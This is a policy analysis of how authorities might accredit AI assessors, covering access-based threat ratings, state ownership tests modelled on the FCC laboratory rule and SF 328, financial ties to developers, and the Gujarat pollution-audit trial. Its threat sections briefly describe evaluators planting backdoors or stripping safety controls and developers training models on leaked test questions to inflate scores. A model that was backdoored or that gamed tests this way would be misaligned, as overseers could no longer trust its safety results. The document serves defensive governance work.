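Read access to a model's internals mainly exposes the developer to theft or leaks. Write access lets an evaluator remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access. They rate its theft risk as only Medium, probably because an evaluator can fine-tune a model through the developer's own interface without holding a copy of the weights.

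The dash for persistence in the reading row is harder to accept, because a tester whose read access outlives its contract could also copy the next version of the model. The paper concludes that persistence amplifies threats "across every access type and level", which contradicts this dash and two others in the same column. An authority should therefore not take a dash to mean that there is no threat.

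The paper describes its ratings as indicative and open to reclassification, and it acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Developers disclose few incidents, so nobody can calculate how often evaluators lose secrets. The ratings show how much a type of access would help an attacker, and an authority would be wrong to read them as probabilities. A threat model will often have to list likelihood as "unknown", but an authority can still rank threats by how bad the consequences are and how few steps the adversary needs.

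### What carries over to certification

Hurel and colleagues limit their study to closed frontier models, whose weights are not public, and to tests by private companies or independent researchers. They distinguish such tests from conformity assessment, so an authority should not apply the study's ratings directly to a notified body or a certifier of management systems.

The method carries over. An authority can list everything an assessor can reach and identify how each item could be lost or misused. The categories of credential compromise and access persistence need no adjustment because, as the authors note, they are general computer security problems. A certifier and a frontier tester have the same problem if they forget to close a freelancer's account, though the certifier has less at stake.

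The training-data row is relevant to notified bodies, which may see a provider's training data early in an assessment. Its High rating for accidental exposure seems right for the stadium's face-matching software, although the taskforce was considering a developer's losses, not harm to the people in the images. If the notified body later obtained the model's parameters, the row for reading internals would apply, and the authority would have to judge how much a stolen copy of the system would be worth.

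Applicant A doesn't fit any row exactly. The closest row is "evaluation data and results", if its clients' documents include their test results. The only High rating in that row is for accidental exposure, which is plausible for a firm whose auditors carry documents between offices.

### False certificates, leaked tests and pooled secrets

The matrix covers harm that access makes possible, so it omits threats that need hardly any access. For example, a state might want a false certificate. Suppose a government owns a company that sells face-matching software abroad and has influence over a notified body. A lenient assessment would open the whole EU market to the software, and the certificate would make buyers less likely to look for any backdoor the government had hidden in it. The government could also use its influence to have the notified body delay or fail a foreign competitor's product.

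I infer this threat from motive and know of no AI case that supports it. I would rank it low for most applicants, but much higher if the same state has a stake in both the assessor and a company in the market it assesses. An applicant's access level doesn't help rank this threat, since Applicant A could issue a false certificate after seeing only documents.

One threat to an assessor's own property is a leak of its test questions. If a developer got Applicant B's questions in advance, it could train its model to answer them. The model would then score well without being any safer, and an observer could easily mistake the higher score for progress. Any other assessor using the same questions would also be misled. Hurel and colleagues consider evaluation data, but they focus on attackers who use it to learn a model's weaknesses. Here the adversary is the client, the developer itself, which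 may not need to steal the questions because it receives any that Applicant B sends to a model on its servers. Applicant A has less to lose from a leak, since it audits against a published standard.

An assessor with several clients also accumulates secrets that no single developer holds. From March to June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received nonpublic information such as how the companies used those models internally, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This doesn't mean that METR held any company's weights, but a thief who gained access to its files on all four companies could compare their models and learn the weaknesses of each.

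METR's researchers can view only the transcripts of models they are authorised to access, according to its February account of how it protects confidential information (METR, 2026). This limits what one dishonest researcher could collect, but it would do less against an intruder with an administrator's rights.

A theft at Comet, which sells a tool for testing AI applications but is not itself an assessor, shows how much an intruder with limited access to a shared store can steal. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, reports that in October an intruder used an inactive account without administrator rights to enter some of the company's internal test workspaces and obtained 29 keys.

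The matrix covers access to one model at a time, so it doesn't account for how many clients an assessor has. Each developer can judge only its own contract with Applicant B, but the accreditation authority can ask for the full client list. It may be the only party able to judge what a thief would gain from all the files together.

### Applicants A and B side by side

Applicant B's access to weights is unusual, because evaluators had rarely, if ever, received model internals by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Authorities may soon see more applicants like B, because in September frontier companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Such access need not include a copy of the weights. Anthropic has named Faculty, Accenture's specialist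 AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters reports that Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see.

The table gives one threat to each applicant for each of the five cases.

| Case | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | A criminal tricks an auditor into revealing a password and threatens to publish a client's known faults | An intelligence service breaks into the servers and copies an unreleased model |
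| Hostility | A freelance auditor sells a client's documents to a rival | An engineer plants a backdoor in a model during testing |
| Coercion | A government orders an auditor to hand over a client's files | The state fund uses the holding company's rights to obtain test results |
| False pass | The firm overlooks a client's faults to keep its fees, and the software goes on rejecting qualified people | The firm leaves a dangerous capability out of its report to keep its access |
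| Accident | An auditor leaves a shared folder open after the audit | A model under test reaches a real company's network |

For Applicant A, I would rank the false pass first. It needs only one step, the client has an obvious motive, and the victims cannot protect themselves. I would rank coercion near the bottom, because few governments would go to much trouble to learn how hiring software is managed. The authority should spend most of its effort on Applicant A's clients and fees. A short set of questions about its owners is enough.

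For Applicant B, robbery and coercion come first because a stolen frontier model cannot be recalled. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier developers' own security as enough that it should disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. If that is right, a firm of 40 people is unlikely to do better. A 15% holding does not normally let its owner run a company, so the coercion threat depends on what else comes with the shares, such as a board seat, a loan or a right to see reports. Applicant B also faces the same pressure as Applicant A to please its clients, and the authority should not neglect this when it considers the threat of espionage.

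The authority should also ask Applicant B what it means by AL3. Hurel and colleagues do not explain how to combine rows of their matrix, but a cautious method is to take the highest rating in each column. If Applicant B can question a model, read its internals and write to them, six of the eight columns are rated High. Without write access, only three are: theft, jailbreak and accidental exposure. If Applicant B has all three types of access plus training data and computing infrastructure, every column is High. The authority cannot simply rule out write access, because some tests require changing a model, for instance to find out whether further training can undo its safety controls. It can make Applicant B justify each type of access separately, and apply the taskforce's proposed controls, such as secure enclaves, to the types that are justified.

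The ranking for Applicant A would also change if its work changed. If it applied to inspect its clients' databases of job candidates, it would have access to the names and work histories of perhaps millions of people. A foreign intelligence service might well want that data, so the authority would have to give more weight to the risk from Applicant A's owners.

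## Checking ownership and links to states

A state can direct an assessor without owning any part of it. Evidence of each kind of state link is found in a different place, so an authority that checks only the share register will miss most of these links.

Applicant B, the frontier tester with a state fund behind its foreign shareholder, has the most familiar kind of link to a state, a chain of shares. Other links can give a state more power than its money would suggest. A government with a single special share may be able to veto a merger or the choice of chief executive. A grant that covers half the salaries carries no votes, but managers will think hard before they upset the government that pays it, or a ministry that buys most of the firm's work. A government can also give legal orders to any company with staff or servers on its territory, even if it has none of these links.

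| Link | Where to look | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held directly | Company register, shareholder list | Side agreements about how to vote |
| Shares held through a chain | Register entry for each company in the chain, beneficial-owner filings | Holdings below the filing threshold, companies in countries with closed registers |
| Board seats and special shares | Articles of association, shareholders' agreement | Informal promises |
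| Grants, loans and contracts | Audited accounts, loan agreements, client list | Money that arrives through an intermediary |
| Staff | Employment records, declarations of outside work | Undeclared payments and family pressure |
| Legal compulsion | Laws of each country where the assessor operates | Secret orders |

Company registers are a good starting point, but companies supply their own entries and many registrars do little to check them. Applicant B's entry would show only the holding company, so the authority would have to find the holding company's own entry abroad to learn about the state fund.

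Beneficial-owner filings are supposed to name a company's ultimate owners, but they do this badly when the owner is a state. EU registers generally record people who hold more than a quarter of a company, so a 15% holding would not appear. They are also designed to list individuals, and a state fund has no individual owner, so even a large stake may produce only the name of a manager. A clean filing from Applicant B would therefore be weak evidence that no state has a stake in it.

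A sworn certification is a signed statement by the applicant that it has no link of a given kind. It won't reveal a link that the applicant wants to hide, but if an authority later discovers the link, it can remove the assessor for making a false statement without having to prove that the state ever used its influence.

Intelligence referrals can reveal links that no document shows, such as covert payments. But the security service may not let the authority show the material to the applicant, and the authority can seldom verify it. American regulators often avoid this problem by using published lists of companies that other agencies have judged to be a risk.

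### The FCC's rule on test laboratories

Before a phone or wireless router goes on sale in the United States, its maker must show that it meets the radio rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Private assessors do much of the checking. A test laboratory measures the device, a telecommunication certification body reviews the results and decides whether to certify it, and a laboratory accreditation body judges whether the laboratory is competent. Recognised laboratories in China test about 75% of certified devices, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025). That order, adopted in May 2025, excludes all three kinds of body if certain states or companies own, control or direct them.

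The FCC calls these states and companies "prohibited entities" and identifies them from existing lists. One is its own Covered List, which names makers of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. Six more come from other parts of the federal government:

- two export-control lists from the Commerce Department;
- the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
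- a similar Treasury list;
- a list of Chinese chipmakers that Congress has barred from federal supply chains;
- a list of firms involved in forced labour in Xinjiang.

The FCC also includes every country or person that the Commerce Department classes as a "foreign adversary". At the time, these were China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

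Using lists spares the FCC from judging each company itself and lets applicants look up whether a company is listed. However, other agencies wrote these lists for other purposes. The FCC acknowledges in a footnote to its full order that the Commerce Department made its findings on foreign adversaries solely for a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains and the rules under it. The forced-labour list fits even less well, because a company's presence on it, though serious, is weak evidence of whether the company would steal a phone's design. The FCC justifies using it by arguing that firms whose goods cannot enter the country should have no part in approving imports.

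A test laboratory, certification body or accreditation body counts as "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the direction of" a prohibited entity in any of these cases:

- The entity directly or indirectly owns or controls 10% or more of its equity, votes or stock.
- The entity has the power to decide important matters for it, whether or not the entity has ever used that power.
- It acts as the entity's agent or at its request, or the entity supervises, directs or finances its activities wholly or for the most part. A body that belongs to the entity's government hierarchy also fails.

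The FCC's examples of important matters include senior appointments, the operating budget, large contracts, the policy for handling confidential information, and the power to appoint or dismiss employees who have access to sensitive technology. The last example suits AI testing well, because if the state fund behind Applicant B could choose the engineers who handle model weights, it would hardly matter how few shares it owned.

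The FCC treats 10% ownership as a reasonable proxy for control and points to similar thresholds in American tax and banking law. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted the FCC to start with bodies wholly owned by a listed company. The FCC replied that a laboratory 99.99% owned by listed companies would then pass.

By contrast, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked about the risk from smaller stakes. The FCC accepted that a holder with less than 10% can have control, for example through shares with extra votes. It therefore requires bodies to report every holder of 5% or more, from any country. The FCC can then look into these holders, and it excludes any body in which a prohibited entity holds 10% or more.

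If three funds belonging to the same state each bought 4.9% of an assessor, they would hold 14.7% together, but none would appear in the report. The FCC's control test covers arrangements to act together, but the FCC would first have to learn that the funds existed. An authority for AI assessors could ask applicants to add up each state's holdings, however small.

Each body must file a signed certification that no prohibited entity owns, controls or directs it, and a list of all holders of 5% or more. The order gave already recognized bodies 30 days from its effective date to certify and 90 days to file the list. New applicants supply both with their request. A body must file again within 30 days of a relevant change of ownership, or within 90 days if one of its owners is added to a government list. The FCC also decided to publish the ownership information on its website, so that manufacturers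 can see who owns a laboratory before they send it an unreleased product.

A2LA, an American accreditation body, objected that its assessors are technical experts, not financial analysts. The FCC answered that accreditation bodies need not investigate ownership, because the laboratory makes the certification and the accreditation body only passes it on. It added that an accreditation body could still be responsible for what it knew or should reasonably have known. National accreditation bodies in Europe would probably raise the same objection if a government asked them to trace the owners of AI assessors. The objection is reasonable, so the work should go to an office with financial investigators.

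When the FCC has reasonable grounds to think that a body is breaking the rule, it sends a letter asking for an explanation or correction. The body has at least 30 days to reply. If its answer is late or inadequate, the FCC withdraws recognition and announces the withdrawal publicly. A missing or false certification is sufficient grounds for withdrawal.

The paragraph on refusing new test laboratories mentions a prohibited entity's 10% interest but not the wider control test, while the paragraph on withdrawal uses the full test. Under a literal reading, the FCC could have to recognise a laboratory that a prohibited entity controls by contract and then start withdrawing the recognition. Once the duty to certify is in force, the certification closes most of this gap, because such a laboratory could not truthfully sign it.

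The FCC estimates that the paperwork will take each body two hours of a lawyer's time and eight hours of office work a year, costing $1,056. The total for all 706 recognised bodies and the companies on the Covered List is less than $800,000. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, an AI assessor with access to valuable models could afford it.

### Laboratories removed since September 2025

The FCC began enforcing the exclusion on 8 September 2025, but the paragraphs on certification and disclosure did not take effect then because the White House budget office first had to review the new paperwork. The FCC delayed those paragraphs indefinitely, and when it changed some of them the next year, it delayed the changes too (FCC, 2026). The first removals therefore came before the duty to certify applied. The FCC could still ask laboratories for other information, and it seems to have relied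 on that and on what it already knew.

Official counts of the removals differ. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), a second order adopted on 30 April 2026, reports action against 15 laboratories by September 2025 and six more in February 2026, for a total of 21. Elsewhere the order gives 23, which may be higher because it includes laboratories whose recognition the FCC did not renew. A footnote lists 23 names, but KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing appears twice, leaving 22 laboratories. The FCC (2026) press release of the same day also gives 23 and describes them all as withdrawals or denials. The order also counts "over sixteen" laboratories removed since September for being part of the Chinese government or belonging to it.

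Plain state ownership, the easiest link to prove, probably decided most cases. The FCC's experience so far is therefore a poor guide to how well its subtler tests would work on an assessor that depends on a state's loans or contracts.

Several companies on the list, including UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), carry the names of both a Western testing group and CCIC, a Chinese state-owned inspection company. A well-known brand is evidence of competence, but an authority still needs the shareholder list of the specific company that applied.

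### Counting Applicant B's chain of shares

There are two common ways to calculate the state fund's stake in Applicant B. The first is to multiply the percentages along the ownership chain. The fund owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 15% of Applicant B, so the fund's economic interest is 9%. This is roughly the share it would receive of any profits that Applicant B paid out and the holding company passed on.

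The other method treats a controlling link as full ownership. The fund owns 60% of the holding company and can normally decide how that company casts all its votes in Applicant B, so the fund's figure is 15%. This is above a 10% threshold, while the figure from multiplication is below it. The authority wants to know who can direct the firm, so votes matter more than profits.

The FCC rule covers indirect holdings but has no formula for calculating them through a chain of owners. Its wording supports counting the fund's interest in Applicant B as 15%, because a body counts as owned when a prohibited entity "has, possesses, or otherwise controls" an interest of 10% or more. A fund that controls the holding company also controls the holding company's interest. Applicant B's lawyers could argue that the fund's equity comes to only 9%, but 10% or more of either equity or votes is enough.

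The FCC already counts votes this way in its rules on foreign ownership of telephone and broadcast licence holders, which it updated in *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026). According to JD Supra's *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes*, an investor with 10% of a limited liability company that holds all the votes in a licensee counts as holding all of them, unless the investor is "insulated", meaning shut out of running the company. Those rules do not govern test laboratories, but the FCC would have a precedent if an applicant insisted on multiplying percentages.

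The difference between the methods grows with the length of the chain:

| State's position | Multiplication | Controlling link counted as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a company that owns 15% of the assessor | 9% | 15% |
| 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, which owns 30% of the assessor | 7.8% | 30% |
| 40% of a company that someone else controls, which owns 30% of the assessor | 12% | 12% |

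Under plain multiplication, a state could bring its calculated share below any threshold by adding companies to the ownership chain. The other method never gives a lower figure than multiplication, because links without control still count at their actual percentage. An authority that accredits AI assessors should adopt this second method and publish the formula, so that applicants can calculate the figure before they apply.

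Under the FCC rule, even a 15% stake would exclude Applicant B only if the fund belonged to a prohibited entity, such as the Chinese government. A French or Saudi government fund would not exclude it, whatever its stake. Both methods put the fund's stake above the 5% disclosure threshold, so the FCC should learn of it.

### The defence questionnaire and the European proposal

Companies that need access to classified US government information fill in Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which covers foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company must disclose whether foreign persons own 5% or more of any class of its shares and whether they can influence who sits on its board. It must also report foreign citizens among its directors and senior managers, contracts with and debts to foreign persons, substantial foreign income, shares held in a way that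 conceals their real owner, and anything else that might give foreigners influence.

Unlike the FCC rule, SF 328 covers foreign links of every nationality, and a "yes" answer leads to a review rather than automatic exclusion. Officials may still approve the company under a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions that keep the foreign owner away from sensitive work.

SF 328 is the better model for a body like Applicant B. Almost any government might want the weights of an unreleased frontier model, including some that no American agency would list as an adversary. If the state fund came from such a country, the FCC rule would produce one line in a disclosure file. SF 328 would also reveal the loans, contracts and board rights, and someone would have to consider them together. That takes trained staff and time, but an authority can manage it for a handful of frontier testers.

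Applicant A audits makers of hiring software by reviewing documents, so the full form would be disproportionate. It would be enough for the applicant to list its owners above 5% and its largest sources of income, and to sign a statement about its government links. The accreditor could ask more questions if the answers raised concerns.

Like the FCC, the European Commission starts from particular countries in its January 2026 proposal to revise the EU Cybersecurity Act. The proposal would let the EU identify states that raise cybersecurity concerns and restrict technology suppliers with ties to them. It mainly targets suppliers, especially of telecoms networks. Even if the final law also covers assessors, it will concern cybersecurity and will not fill the gap on ownership in Article 31 of the AI Act. EU legislators could fill that gap by adding a condition to Article 31.

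### Does nationality stand in for risk?

The FCC's 2025 rule restricts bodies based on who controls them, not where they are, but the agency has also considered restricting them by location. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Bans “Bad Labs” Connected to Foreign Adversaries* (2025) describes a proposal to bar any body "physically or legally located" in a foreign adversary country. Under one version, a body could avoid the ban by showing that it posed no security risk. The FCC's 2026 proposals on laboratory location also concern trade reciprocity, and belong under the topic of recognizing foreign assessors.

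A separate FCC scheme uses nationality directly. A January 2026 FCC fact sheet describes a requirement that many companies holding FCC licences or authorisations declare whether they are under "foreign adversary control". According to *FCC Establishes Broadly Applicable Ownership Reporting and Information Collection Regime*, the relevant persons include any citizen of an adversary country who is not also an American citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese citizen living in Paris with a dominant 10% stake could therefore put a company in the same category as a Chinese ministry would.

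The argument for such tests is that they are cheap, predictable and hard for an applicant to talk its way around. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that companies under Chinese jurisdiction cannot credibly show independence because Chinese security laws compel them to cooperate with the state. If that is true, no paperwork from an individual company could establish its independence.

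Screening by nationality errs in both directions. It would flag a founder who left China after a quarrel with the government and miss an agent with a Canadian passport. It would also miss the risk from friendly states, which spy on each other's industries too. Nationality is better used to decide how closely to look. A holder from a country with a record of stealing technology would justify a deeper check, and the decision would then depend on whether that holder had a workable route to the assessor's secrets or findings.

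### Weak evidence and lost capacity

There is little public proof that test laboratories sabotage products or steal designs for governments. A Chinese industry body, the Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, told the FCC that the system had worked without national security incidents and that laboratories neither modify products nor hold information that could threaten security. The FCC did not name an incident in its reply. It called its measures proactive and relied partly on the Justice Department, which described how a compromised laboratory could overlook faults, manipulate results or collect secrets from many manufacturers.

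In its 2026 order, the FCC recounts a story from a book about Apple in China. Soon after the iPhone X appeared, Apple executives found that phones from Huawei, Oppo and Vivo closely resembled it. But by then anyone could buy an iPhone X and copy it, so the story shows that rivals imitate quickly and gives no reason to suspect a laboratory.

The weak evidence counts against the FCC's rule, though less than it first appears, because careful theft leaves little trace and governments may classify what they find. Such evidence can justify asking a body about its ownership, which takes little effort, but it is a poorer reason to exclude a body that has never done anything wrong. The FCC's readiness to go straight to exclusion is therefore the more doubtful part of its rule.

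The industry body's argument is also weaker for AI than for phones, because some evaluators can alter or copy a model. The argument is stronger for Applicant A, because an ownership rule that excluded foreign firms from the kind of work it does would mostly protect domestic competitors.

Excluding assessors also reduces testing capacity. In 2025, the FCC dismissed warnings about disruption as speculative and refused a longer transition. A year later, it wrote that removing laboratories had "reduced the supply of testing" and introduced a faster approval track to encourage testing in the United States and partner countries. The removed laboratories were about 3% of the recognised bodies, but American laboratories tested only 3.6% of newly approved devices in 2024, so there was little domestic capacity to take over the work.

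AI assessment has even less spare capacity. Very few organisations can test a frontier model competently, and notified bodies for AI may not exist before 2027. If an authority refused one of five capable evaluators, developers would have less choice, the other four would be harder to replace, and tests might become shorter. Authorities therefore have reason to begin ownership checks before demand peaks, and to consider a narrower scope, such as access to a model's outputs but not its weights, before refusing an applicant.

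The FCC considered requiring only disclosure, an even milder option that the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification firms, thought would be enough. The FCC answered that disclosure would not keep a dangerous owner out and would force officials to review companies one by one, leaving laboratories uncertain of the outcome. The concern about individual review is fair when there are 706 bodies to supervise, but an authority with a dozen frontier testers can review each one, and probably should.

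Excluding assessors can also lead to trade complaints. China's market regulator objected that the 2026 order's requirement to disclose where laboratory staff work breached World Trade Organization rules against discrimination. The FCC replied that the provisions the regulator cited do not apply to conditions for accrediting assessors. That is the FCC's own interpretation, and a country that adopted its ownership test for AI assessors should expect the same objection.

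### Every state can compel its own companies

The FCC prefers American laboratories partly because it "can legally" compel them to answer its questions. A Chinese official could give the same reason for preferring a Chinese laboratory. American intelligence and police agencies can also demand data from American companies, sometimes in secret, so a European developer worried about legal compulsion has reason to ask an American evaluator about it too.

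Legal systems differ in whether a company can challenge an order before an independent court, whether the law limits what the state may demand, and whether anyone outside the government reviews secret orders. These differences matter, and an authority can ask a lawyer in the applicant's home country about them and compare the answers. Some countries will do much worse than others, and this comparison is a better basis for treating them differently than a list that another agency compiled for export control.

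No assessor can rule out government compulsion, so the authority should assume that an assessor's home government could order it to hand over any frontier weights it holds. The surest protection is for the assessor to hold as little as possible, for example by examining the model on the developer's premises.

### When the domestic government is on every side

Ownership rules of this kind focus on foreign ties. SF 328 covers foreign interests, and the FCC's list of foreign adversaries does not include the United States. The FCC also does not object to government ownership in itself, since by its own account most of the laboratory accreditation bodies it recognises in partner countries are government agencies.

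A home government can have its own reasons to influence an assessment. Suppose a ministry buys a face-matching system for the police. Under the AI Act, a public authority takes the place of the notified body for that system, so the state is both assessor and customer. If the state's investment fund also bought shares in the developer, the government would have reason to want the system to pass, because a failed assessment would delay the police, embarrass the ministry and reduce the value of the fund's shares. It would have little reason to steal the model, which it can obtain by contract.

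There are good reasons to let a public body do the assessment. Officials answer to parliaments and courts in ways that private firms do not, and a commercial assessor might be a greater security risk for police systems. But the public body still has an interest in the result, and a minister who wants the system quickly may be better able than any shareholder to pressure the assessor into passing it.

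The assessing office should therefore not report to the minister who buys the system or manages the investment. It should publish the state's holdings in the developer alongside its findings, as far as security allows. For important systems, an assessor without ties to that government should repeat the decisive tests. The accreditation authority has a similar problem, because it usually belongs to the same government. It should ask about links to every government, including its own, and a parliamentary auditor or similar body outside the ministries should be able to read the answers.

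## Checking financial ties to AI developers

A developer can influence an assessor because it usually chooses and pays the assessor. It may also own part of the assessor, buy other services from it or hire its staff. Each of these ties gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. An assessor can be lenient without lying, for example by testing the easy cases first and running out of time for the hard ones, or by describing a serious fault as minor.

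Suppose Applicant A, the firm that certifies makers of hiring software, has 20 clients that pay about the same. It could survive losing one, which would cut its income by about 5%. If a single client provided 40% of its income, the managers would have that fee in mind whenever they read a draft report about the client. The standard for certifiers already bars Applicant A from advising its clients, but the certification fee itself still creates pressure.

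Access can matter more than fees to frontier testers, as METR and Redwood Research's admission about their Hugging Face report suggests. Developers also let testers use their models for free, and an authority that asked only about cash would miss this support.

Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. Donations can also tie an assessor to a developer, because a donor's wealth may come from shares in one, so the authority should ask about large donors as well.

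Selling other services to an audit client can create a conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. The consulting meant that Arthur Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. Enron later collapsed in an accounting scandal.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

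An assessor's financial ties can also change quickly. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI, a company best known for labelling training data. Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI. It also sold evaluations of AI models, according to Capital Brief's *Meta completes $22b Scale AI deal, hires CEO Alexandr Wang*.

Accounts of the price Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI differ slightly. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gives $14.35 billion. O'Brien (2025) uses a rounder figure in the title *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) says around $15 billion. Axios also reports that the shares carry no voting rights.

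Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes, so a rule that counted only votes would have put it at zero. But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board. The two companies also agreed to do substantially more business with each other, which made Scale more dependent on Meta as a customer. Scale planned to pass the proceeds of Meta's investment to its shareholders, including employees who held shares.

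The stake would have counted under the FCC's test for laboratories, because 10% of the equity is enough even without voting rights. This is also the better rule for AI developers, because a shareholder without votes can still refuse to invest again, and managers who may need more money will consider what that shareholder wants.

If Scale evaluated a model from one of Meta's rivals after the deal, the rival would have to worry about a harsh report and about its secrets reaching Meta. Scale's interim chief executive promised to keep serving other customers, but Axios expected other developers to be wary of sharing data with the company. Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort* reports that Google and Microsoft were moving away from Scale over such concerns. Particle.news is an aggregator and therefore a weak source, and its report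 concerns data labelling. The effect on Scale's evaluation work is unverified, and the deal does not prove that a new owner corrupted any test results.

An AI assessor should have to notify its accreditation authority before it signs a deal that would change its ownership. The FCC gives laboratories 30 days after a relevant change of ownership to report it, but by then a new director could have seen clients' files. The assessor's contracts should also let clients recover or destroy their confidential material before the deal closes.

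### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment rules comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified private firm to audit them every year. The firm visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, this looked like a sound accreditation scheme. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

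Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which made four changes:

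- The researchers picked an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

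Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures for this pollutant fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking too good to be true.

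The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. This is the most important result for an accreditation authority, because it means that keeping out a few bad firms through better vetting would not have prevented all the false reports. The regulator had certified all of these firms, and what they reported depended on how they were paid and whether anyone checked.

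Honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, or 0.11 lower if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator warned of closure or ordered a plant's power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

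Because the trial made all four changes at once, it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the comparison was not randomised.

### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and that two years may be too short to see problems such as the people who do the repeat checks starting to collude with the auditors. But they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. There is no clear reason to think AI is an exception.

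Applicant A's market is the closer match because the work follows a published standard and clients can shop around for a cheap or lenient certifier. An authority could send a second auditor to re-examine a random sample of its files. It should be more cautious about paying auditors for accuracy. Honest auditors are more likely to disagree about whether a company manages risk well than about a chimney reading, so a bonus for agreement would teach them to guess each other's opinions. The second auditor should look for faults that any competent person would have reported, such as a missing test record.

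Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier testing because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, and some specialise in a single kind of risk. A new tester also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and for complex work of this sort Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. An authority could instead give each developer a shortlist of two or three approved testers with the right specialism. This would leave the developer some choice but make it harder to seek out a lenient tester.

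Repeating a frontier test also gives another organisation access to the model, which increases the security risk. The authority could reduce that risk by having the second tester work on the developer's premises and repeat only the tests that decided the result. Both testers would need the same version of the model, and their results would still vary somewhat because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

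The findings on penalties suggest a risk for Illinois, where the state will receive a redacted audit report. If an unfavourable report has no consequences for the developer, changing how auditors are paid may make reports more honest without changing the developer's behaviour.

### Independence rules for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues make detailed proposals for frontier auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. But their rules would also bind their employers, which makes the proposals more credible.

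One proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. Everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they own in the company, because so many experts hold some that a complete ban could leave too few people to do the work. The rule is harder to apply to people who own index funds, which may hold shares in a listed developer, and to former employees of a private developer, who may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

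The paper also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their income. The usual limit in other fields is 10% or 15%. If every client paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%, and an evaluator whose only clients were four frontier developers would get 25% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for frontier auditors may have to be higher, and add that a firm could stay under it by taking on other work.

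Tests of fee dependence favour large consulting groups. A group with thousands of clients would pass any such test, even if another of its divisions sold a great deal to the developer. The authority should therefore count all the business that the whole group does with the developer.

Brundage and colleagues think that banning payment that depends on an assessment's results is not enough, so they list other sources of money: insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence, and they call for progress by the end of 2026.

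Insurers have a reason to want accurate findings, but only about harms they cover, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. A regulator's fund would be closest to what worked in the Gujarat trial. The researchers raised the money for that trial themselves, so it does not show whether developers would accept a permanent charge.

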